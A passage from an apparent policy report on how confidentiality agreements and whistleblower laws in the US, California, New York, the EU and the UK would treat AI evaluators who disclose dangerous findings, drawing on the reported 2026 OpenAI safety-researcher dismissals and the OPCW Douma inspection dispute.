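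The campaign achieved most of its first principle and some of its second at OpenAI and Anthropic. AIWI mentions no company that has accepted the fourth. The companies also did not give up any legal power. AIWI quotes a Lawfare article which observed that OpenAI's promises left any AI company free to propose similar contracts in future.

Changing the contracts may not have changed what people felt able to publish. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Kokotajlo had left months earlier and had strong views about the company, so his account is weak evidence by itself. But METR disclosed in 2026 that OpenAI's communications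 team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with his account.

Nanda, the one current employee who signed by name, still works at Google DeepMind and leads a research team there. However, the letter did not accuse any company of specific failings or reveal anything confidential, so Nanda's case does not show how a company would treat an employee who shared sensitive information with outsiders.

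### The dismissals of October 2026

That question came up at OpenAI two years later. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before helping to run OpenAI's programme for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

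OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 8 October, they published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave their own version of events on X. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

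The three described different conversations. Korbak said that he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety and told that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and OpenAI put nothing in writing.

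Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree on limits that would keep their models "monitorable", so that developers could still catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Balesni's account of the exit call, quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI complained of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that Balesni had leaked intellectual property. Balesni denied sharing any and called the firing pretextual. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

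OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed in with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. Her explanation did not involve outside evaluators.

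The letter also addressed accusations the three had heard second-hand. They denied being the source for an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and said the article had damaged their work on monitoring. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer.

OpenAI gave journalists a little more detail but did not specify the violations. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that the three had each broken rules more than once and that, in NPR's paraphrase, the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of the mishandling did involve that group. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research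 leader strongly agreed with the three former employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Some evidence supports that claim. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, and it would be strange for a company that wanted to silence dissent to tolerate the petition and then dismiss three people for their opinions. Wang's case also supports OpenAI's statement that the matter went beyond METR. An employer may also have good legal reasons not to publish the findings of an investigation into named individuals.

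OpenAI's case, however, depends on its policies having been clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its internal rules "in real time". If so, a contact could have broken a rule that did not exist when the work began, or that nobody had explained. OpenAI could have settled this point by publishing the policy as it stood in August, without revealing anything about the three people. They may have shared more than they should have without OpenAI ever having made the limits clear.

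METR declined to comment to NPR and did not publicly support or contradict Korbak, who had helped it investigate OpenAI and then lost his job. Because METR had received Korbak's messages, it was probably the outside organisation best placed to say whether they were unusual. But it also had confidential information to protect and wanted further access to OpenAI, which was still negotiating terms with evaluators that month. NPR reported no reason for METR's decision, and METR may have thought that it should not interfere in a personnel dispute.

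EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) was still reporting the same two accounts on 23 October. The three researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. In November, OpenAI named METR among its first embedded assessors, though critics found the access in the new programme much narrower than Altman had promised.

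### Who will talk to an evaluator?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The three had an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's employees became more cautious. But the dismissals could have that effect even if the three had done something wrong. Colleagues who know that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, but do not know what he did wrong, cannot tell which conversations are safe, so it is sensible for them to say less in all of them.

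Outside evaluators have reason to worry about this because they rely on a developer's staff to tell them where to look. In the hypothetical case, someone on the developer's safety team might know that the release version's safeguards fail on the kind of question the employee had tested. Telling the evaluators so could help them more than another week of testing.

An evaluator who used the remark could also expose the person who made it. If only four people knew about the failed safeguard, the developer could quickly find out who had talked. The evaluator could try to reproduce the failure independently and report only that result, which would give the source some protection. Otherwise, they may have to choose between giving a stronger warning and protecting a colleague's job. Barnes had described this kind of pressure in 2024, when she listed making life harder for a critic's collaborators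 as one informal way a company can discourage criticism.

The three researchers had asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company's November protocols cover conversations with these organisations, and clear rules should help people like Korbak. But Apollo Research's team must bring in OpenAI when an employee approaches it without pre-approval. The right-to-warn signatories had wanted nearly the opposite, an anonymous route from employees to independent experts.

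OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling some of these conversations to protect its trade secrets. Employees can also report a danger anonymously through the company's hotline. But the person who answers it works for or reports to OpenAI, and may be less able than the evaluators to judge a claim about pathogens or monitoring.

Senators have taken an interest in whether anyone above the executives oversees this relationship. Three weeks before news of the dismissals broke, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions for OpenAI about its Safety and Security Committee's role in overseeing the Hugging Face investigation and the work with independent auditors. The three researchers addressed their letter to the same committee.

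Readers of an evaluation report have almost no way to detect this problem. Apollo and Transluce can tell them about important cuts, but not about a warning an engineer decided not to give.

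## Which laws would protect an evaluator who disclosed?

An evaluator with an urgent finding would do better to rely on a statute than on a company's promise not to retaliate, because the promise is only as reliable as the company. The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. It has many narrow ones, which differ in who they cover, what those people may report, who may receive the report, and whether the law overrides a confidentiality agreement.

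Most of these laws assume that the whistleblower works for the company they are reporting. In the hypothetical pathogen case, the employee works for the evaluation organisation and wants to report the developer. A law against retaliatory dismissal would prohibit the organisation from firing the employee in retaliation, but it would not stop the developer from suing either of them or ending the organisation's access to its models.

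The developer's options depend partly on what the employee signed. If the employee personally promised to keep the developer's secrets, the developer could sue them for breach of contract. If only the organisation signed, the developer's contract claim would be against the organisation, and it would probably have to rely on trade-secret law against the employee.

### California's law for AI developers

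California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added whistleblower rules for AI to the state's Labor Code. They apply to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main protection is for a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk.

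LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court could read the definition more narrowly, perhaps to include only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of a few listed ways. One is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, which is almost exactly what the employee found.

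LawAI objects that the threshold is hard to calculate and has no precedent in similar laws. A risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count. The objection matters less for an engineered pathogen, which could easily harm more than 50 people. The whistleblower also needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. The developer would have a better chance with the exclusion for publicly available information, since it could argue that the model had only repeated what a student could find in a library.

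The report must go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list omits journalists and outside evaluators, so this part of the law would not protect an engineer at the developer who told METR or Apollo Research that a safeguard had failed.

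SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. As OnLabor notes, a developer therefore can't get around the law by having its staff sign a broad non-disclosure agreement.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. This schedule would be little use to someone with only ten days to act. LawAI adds that a company could probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

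The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Both amounts are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law.

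Legal protection for an evaluator who discloses doesn't ensure that anyone will act on the report. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless the developer has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### Why outside testers fall outside it

LawAI finds that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting or for helping a government investigation. California's whistleblower rules protect employees but not contractors, so SB 53 does not protect a freelance tester unless a court decides that the tester was really an employee. LawAI thinks a court could decide this for someone who worked full-time for one company on a long contract.

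An evaluator's employee works for the evaluator, not the developer. Their lawyer could argue that they are still a "covered employee", because the definition does not specify whose employee the person must be, and assessing the risk of critical safety incidents is an evaluator's job. This argument is probably weak, because the rest of the section is written as if covered employees work for the developer. For instance, it requires the developer to display notices of their rights in its workplaces.

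The employee may get some help from an older rule, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which prohibits any California employer from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeal court held that the section also covers reports of violations by third parties. An evaluation organisation in California therefore could not lawfully dismiss an employee for telling the Attorney General that a developer had broken SB 53.

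The employee could have difficulty identifying a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer had promised in its framework not to release a model with this ability without certain safeguards, and the employee had good reason to think those safeguards were missing, a report would probably qualify for protection. If the framework left the decision to the developer's judgment, releasing a dangerous model might not be a violation. Section 1102.5 also would not stop the developer from suing.

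SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, took a broader approach. It would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing the most serious risks. The main reason to include these people is that developers use them for the work that reveals dangers. LawAI notes that companies often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

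According to LawAI, one advantage of the narrow definition is that people responsible for safety are best placed to judge a risk, so their reports will be better informed. But this is a reason to limit the law's protection to people with expertise, and an outside biosecurity tester may have more of it than the developer's own staff.

Other arguments against covering outsiders are stronger. Outside evaluators may work for several competing developers, so a leak could do more commercial damage. Remedies designed for employees are also awkward to apply to them, since a court can order a company to reinstate an employee but would find it harder to order a developer to keep inviting an evaluator. And while testing remains voluntary, a developer that fears outside whistleblowers can invite fewer outsiders. A law that protected only confidential reports to government would considerably reduce the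 risk of commercial damage and, to some extent, developers' reason to invite fewer outsiders.

### New York protects reports of danger

New York Labor Law section 740 covers more people and more kinds of danger. Since its 2022 amendments, it has protected former employees, as well as individual independent contractors who are not themselves employers. A protected disclosure can concern either a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the law sets no minimum number of deaths for that danger.

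The whistleblower may go to a supervisor or a public body, which includes Congress, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not act. In the hypothetical case, the developer already knows about the finding and has decided to release the model anyway.

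A freelance tester working directly for a developer under New York law would therefore have a good claim if the developer ended the contract in retaliation. Someone employed by an evaluation organisation would have a weaker claim, because the section protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and the developer is not their employer. They could argue that their own organisation had created a danger by agreeing to leave the finding out of its report, but the organisation would reply that it had no power to stop the release.

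Section 740 also does not expressly void confidentiality agreements. It would discourage a New York employer from punishing someone for breaking one, but it is much less explicit than SB 53.

### Can the developer sue?

One federal rule protects an evaluator's employee against the developer. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress passed in 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an individual is immune from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The immunity applies to any "individual", whoever employs them. It also covers trade secrets in court documents that the individual files under seal.

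The immunity has two large gaps. It applies only if the person makes the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law might not be protected. It also covers claims under "any Federal or State trade secret law" but doesn't mention breach of contract, so a developer might lose its trade-secret claim and still sue over the confidentiality agreement. The immunity doesn't excuse someone who obtained the material by breaking into a system.

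Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality contracts with their employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages for wilful misappropriation, or its legal fees, from a person it failed to notify. A freelance tester therefore has reason to look for the notice before signing. Someone employed by an evaluation organisation may find it only in their employment contract, if at all.

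Securities law offers more protection against confidentiality agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any person to impede an individual from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A developer is a "person" and an evaluator's employee is an "individual", so the rule applies even though the developer doesn't employ them. If the developer had told investors that outside testers had found no serious biological risk, the employee could tell the SEC about the pathogen finding. The rule would probably not help if the developer had not misled investors.

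American courts can also refuse to enforce a contract when the public interest against enforcement clearly outweighs the reasons for it, according to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. A confidential report about a pathogen seems a strong candidate for this protection. But the employee would learn whether the court agreed only after being sued, much as Dr Egdell did in England.

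### The federal bills

In May 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons and four colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill written specifically for AI whistleblowers. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). That month, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

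In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI legislation, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. There is no sign that any version of the whistleblower bill has passed since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect them when they report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. Reports could go to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, or a suitable person at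 the whistleblower's employer.

This would be a major improvement for the developer's staff, because they would no longer have to identify a broken law. But *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete the words about a failure to respond. It argues that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. In the hypothetical case, the developer did respond, by disputing the severity of the finding. The bill would reduce this problem by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that the conduct they report meets the definition.

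How much the bill would help an evaluator depends on its definition of "employer", which is someone who pays the covered individual for work. A developer that pays a freelance tester directly would be the tester's employer, but one that deals with an evaluation organisation would not be the employer of that organisation's staff. Gitau and colleagues conclude that a researcher at an evaluation organisation would not be a covered individual in relation to the developer.

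The researcher would still have some protection against their own employer, because the bill's wording does not require the AI violation to be the employer's. If an evaluation organisation dismissed them for taking the pathogen finding to Congress, they could seek reinstatement, twice their lost pay with interest, and other damages. They would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if there was no final decision within 180 days, by which time the model would have been on the market for months.

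The bill also bars contracts from waiving the rights it creates. Gitau and colleagues read this as preventing an employer from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure. But the evaluator's employee would have those rights only against their own employer, so the provision may not stop the developer from suing. Gitau and colleagues also worry that staff who don't know their rights would obey an unenforceable agreement, and propose banning such agreements outright, as the SEC rule does.

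The proposal would extend the bill to anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system, or related safety information, under a written agreement. The ban on retaliation would apply to any entity whose contract lets it influence that person's work for the developer. These terms fit outside evaluation well and would cover unpaid work such as Transluce's at OpenAI. Congress would still need to specify whether lawsuits and the withdrawal of future access count as retaliation, because the bill was written with the terms and conditions of someone's work in mind.

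Gitau and colleagues cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court held that a law against corporate fraud protects the employees of a public company's private contractors. This is a useful but limited precedent for protecting evaluators, because the workers in *Lawson* were suing their own employer, and the case did not give them a defence against a lawsuit by the employer's client.

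The bipartisan bills on frontier AI offer evaluators less. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, includes a whistleblower clause. The clause would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The summary does not mention dangers that break no law, so the clause may not cover the pathogen finding.

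*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no clause protecting individual whistleblowers. It would create a confidential way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but these are events that have already happened, such as a theft of model weights or actual harm, so a dangerous model awaiting release would not count. The bill would impose reporting duties on licensed verification organisations and shield them from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. That immunity would not cover a developer's claim that someone had leaked its secrets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

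Both proposals could also weaken state law. The FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Retaliation is not on that list, so SB 53's whistleblower section might survive. But if Congress displaced SB 53's transparency rules, employees would have fewer violations to report. The June draft would go further. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically target AI model development.

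Another bill, from October, would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). That description fits a developer's employee much better than someone at an outside organisation.

### The European Union covers the evaluator

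The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) best fits the evaluator's position. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed people, and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The breach can be in their own organisation or in another they deal with through that work. An evaluator's employee and a freelance tester therefore qualify, even though neither is on the developer's staff.

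From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who report suspected breaches of EU law, so it doesn't cover a danger that involves no such breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so releasing a model that gives expert help with a pathogen, without adequate safeguards, could itself be a breach. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and can report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to.

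Evaluators can report to a public authority without first telling the developer or their own employer. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, runs a reporting channel specifically for AI. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind.

The directive also allows people to go public if they have reported to an authority and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They need not wait if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. An employee who expected the developer to publish a dangerous model's weights in ten days could make that argument.

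The directive goes further than the American laws in protecting people who disclose confidential information. A person who meets its conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret, provided they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. A contract can't waive this protection. The necessity condition would matter a great deal in biology, where showing the transcript to the AI Office might well be necessary but posting it online almost certainly would not be.

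The directive also protects legal entities that a whistleblower works for, which would include the evaluation organisation, and it prohibits retaliation such as ending a contract for goods or services early. A developer that cancelled an evaluation because a tester had reported the developer could therefore be breaking the law. Retaliation would be harder to prove if the developer chose a different evaluator the following year.

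The main uncertainty for an American evaluator is whether they could use the directive's protections. EU countries implement the directive through their own laws, and a Californian dismissed by a Californian employer might struggle to persuade a European court to hear the case. Even a favourable European ruling might not stop a lawsuit in California. The developer would be more exposed to a European claim if it employed the evaluator in Europe or had signed the agreement through a European subsidiary.

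### The United Kingdom protects the job

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They cover employees and other "workers", including many freelancers who do the work personally, but usually not someone running a business that has the developer as a client. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is a likely danger to someone's health or safety, which would cover the pathogen finding even if the worker could not identify a broken law.

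The danger can come from someone other than the worker's employer. If the danger mainly concerns another person's conduct, the worker can report it to that person, so the law would protect an evaluator's employee who bypassed their director and reported such a danger to the developer. The worker can also report to a lawyer, or to a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its responsibilities. Reports to a government testing institute that was not on that list would have to meet the stricter rules for other recipients.

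Those stricter rules also apply to disclosures to journalists. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances. Normally they must also have already reported the information or have a good reason not to, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation. The act drops that last requirement for "exceptionally serious" failures. A tribunal would then consider whom the worker had told, so approaching a government expert would be easier to defend than approaching a newspaper.

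Section 43J of the 1996 act makes an agreement between a worker and their employer void to the extent that it stops the worker from making a protected disclosure. It doesn't cover the developer's contract with the evaluation organisation or, in most cases, a confidentiality form that the developer asks a visiting evaluator to sign. The act extends the meaning of "employer" to some businesses that use staff supplied by others, so an embedded evaluator might argue that the developer was their employer too, but that would be difficult if the evaluation organisation directed the work. If that argument failed, they would need the public-interest defence from *W v. Egdell*.

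### Evaluators who work for governments

Staff at government testing institutes have different rights. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may go to the press unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires the information to be kept secret in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs. An employee of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could therefore have more freedom to warn the public than an employee of METR.

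That freedom might not extend to the developer's secrets. A separate criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1905, forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn through their work unless the law authorises it. A general warning that a model was dangerous would be safer than a description of how the developer built it.

Classification narrows the options much further. A federal employee who gives classified findings to a journalist loses this protection, however serious the danger. They can still report to an inspector general (an official who investigates misconduct within an agency) or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases. They can also tell Congress if the information was classified by an agency outside the intelligence community and does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. Separate rules for employees and contractors of the intelligence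 agencies protect reports to a limited set of officials and congressional committees.

The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It could classify a pathogen result from its own laboratory, but normally not the same result from a private evaluator who had used no government material. An evaluator who agrees to use classified test questions may therefore give up some of their ability to warn people.

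Federal secrecy agreements must state that they do not override employees' whistleblower rights. According to *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026), the Trump administration was nevertheless considering a large expansion of non-disclosure agreements at federal agencies in September 2026. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if they were disciplined for violating these agreements.

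Private evaluators with federal funding have some protection too. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, a federal contractor or grant recipient may not punish an employee for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. This could protect the employee in the hypothetical case if their organisation held a government grant, but again only from their employer. *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that the House debated a bill on 30 November to strengthen contractors' protections, including when a federal official orders the reprisal, but postponed the vote.

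British government evaluators face stricter rules. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to make certain damaging disclosures about security, defence or international relations without authority. The House of Lords confirmed in *R v. Shayler* (2002) that the act's main offences have no public-interest defence. Employment law does not protect an evaluator who commits one of these offences, because its whistleblower protections exclude disclosures that are crimes.

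### The pathogen case under each law

The next table assumes that, before the release, the person confidentially reports the finding to a public authority entitled to receive it, and that the law in question applies to them. The freelance tester works directly for the developer. The evaluator's employee has two columns, one for protection from dismissal and one for protection from a lawsuit.

| Law | Developer's employee | Evaluator's employee: dismissal by own employer | Evaluator's employee: lawsuit by the developer | Freelance tester |
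|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Protected if responsible for safety risks | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| California section 1102.5 | Protected if reporting a suspected violation | Protected if reporting a suspected violation | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York section 740 | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Doubtful, as the danger is another company's | Not protected | Protected, usually after telling the developer |
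| US trade-secret immunity | Trade-secret claims only, for a suspected violation | Does not apply to dismissal | Trade-secret claims only, for a suspected violation | Trade-secret claims only, for a suspected violation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Would be protected | Would be protected | Probably not protected | Would be protected |
| EU directive and AI Act | Protected if reporting a suspected breach | Protected if reporting a suspected breach | Protected if reporting a suspected breach | Protected if reporting a suspected breach |
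| UK Employment Rights Act | Protected | Protected | Usually not protected | Depends on working arrangements |

More than one country's law can apply to the same disclosure. Suppose the employee works in London for a British organisation, the developer is in San Francisco, and Californian law governs its contract. If the employee reported the pathogen finding to a suitable British regulator, British law would probably protect their job. The developer could still sue in California, and it is doubtful that the trade-secret immunity would help the employee there. The immunity covers confidential reports to federal, state or local officials, and a British regulator does not clearly count as one.

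## What happened when arms inspectors disagreed with what was released?

Arms inspectors have worked under secrecy agreements for decades. Many work for international organisations, which are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so national whistleblower laws rarely help them. The best-known recent dispute concerns a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Two inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, objected to how the organisation had handled the evidence, and confidential documents appeared online.

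### Why inspectors promise secrecy

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, lets a state make information confidential simply by designating it so. The Director-General, who runs the organisation, can classify additional information. The OPCW can publish general information if its member states approve, and other information if the state concerned consents. Otherwise, it can release confidential material only through procedures that the member states have agreed.

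Inspectors must not tell any outside government, organisation or person what they learn, even after they leave. They also sign personal secrecy agreements that expire five years after the job ends, compared with two years in one of OpenAI's published contracts. They must not record anything they notice by accident that is unrelated to the convention. An inspector who came across signs of a biological weapons programme in a chemical plant would apparently have to leave them out of the notes.

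States insist on these confidentiality rules because inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites, and a leak could reveal a valuable process to a foreign competitor. Nuclear inspectors might also learn how to build a bomb, so researchers have designed warhead-inspection equipment that hides its measurements from the people using it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has similar rules. Its standard agreement with states requires it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It can pass specific findings to its governing board, but it can publish even a summary of the nuclear material it monitors only if the states concerned agree. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis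 et al., 2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary.

This secrecy has limits, because the OPCW must routinely give its member states the data they need to be confident that the others are complying. An AI developer, by contrast, can often keep a finding from every government. But under the annex, one person, the Director-General, oversees staff secrecy agreements, opens investigations into leaks, imposes punishments and can waive an inspector's legal immunity. The annex contains no procedure for an inspector who thinks one of the organisation's reports is wrong.

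### The reports on Douma

On 7 April 2018, more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that government forces were attacking. The United States, Britain and France blamed Bashar al-Assad's government for a chemical attack and fired missiles at Syrian targets a week later. Syria and its ally Russia said rebels had staged the attack.

The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission with authority to decide whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, wrote most of a draft report of more than 100 pages. The OPCW published a 34-page interim version in July and held back the rest for further analysis, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), which is detailed but openly hostile to Whelan's supporters. The final report of 1 March 2019 found "reasonable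 grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and said it was probably chlorine gas.

Much of the argument concerned two yellow gas cylinders. One lay on a balcony above a hole in the floor, and the other on a bed, apparently after crashing through the roof. Ian Henderson, another OPCW inspector, concluded in an engineering assessment that someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from the air. This mattered because the rebels had no aircraft. The assessment is dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report, which did not mention it. In May, a group of academics and activists who disputed the accusations against Assad published a leaked copy.

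### What the inspectors said

Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018. Whelan (2026) describes two main objections in an article for The Grayzone, an outlet that had championed the inspectors. The final report omitted the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. It also left out that some chlorinated chemicals at the site were at levels expected in nature.

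By this account, Whelan spent months trying to raise the matter privately. He wrote to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, in March 2019 and received no reply. In April he asked a senior director to arrange a meeting and offered to fly to the Netherlands, but Arias's chief of cabinet told him to send another letter. Arias wrote back in June, after the engineering assessment had leaked, and reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan emailed two former colleagues who had met the toxicologists with him. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who replied, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person." The same day, the OPCW notified Whelan that he was a suspect in the leak.

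In October 2019 Whelan presented his evidence to an invited panel in Brussels, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents the following month. In January 2020 Henderson publicly briefed a meeting that Russia organised for members of the UN Security Council. According to a United Nations summary (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" that a chemical attack had occurred. He also said that he was not a whistleblower, and that science and engineering should settle the question.

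### The OPCW's reply

The OPCW responded by investigating possible breaches of confidentiality. Its own deputy head led the inquiry with help from two outside investigators, according to Melono's *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020). The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) drew on interviews with 29 people. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW rejected.

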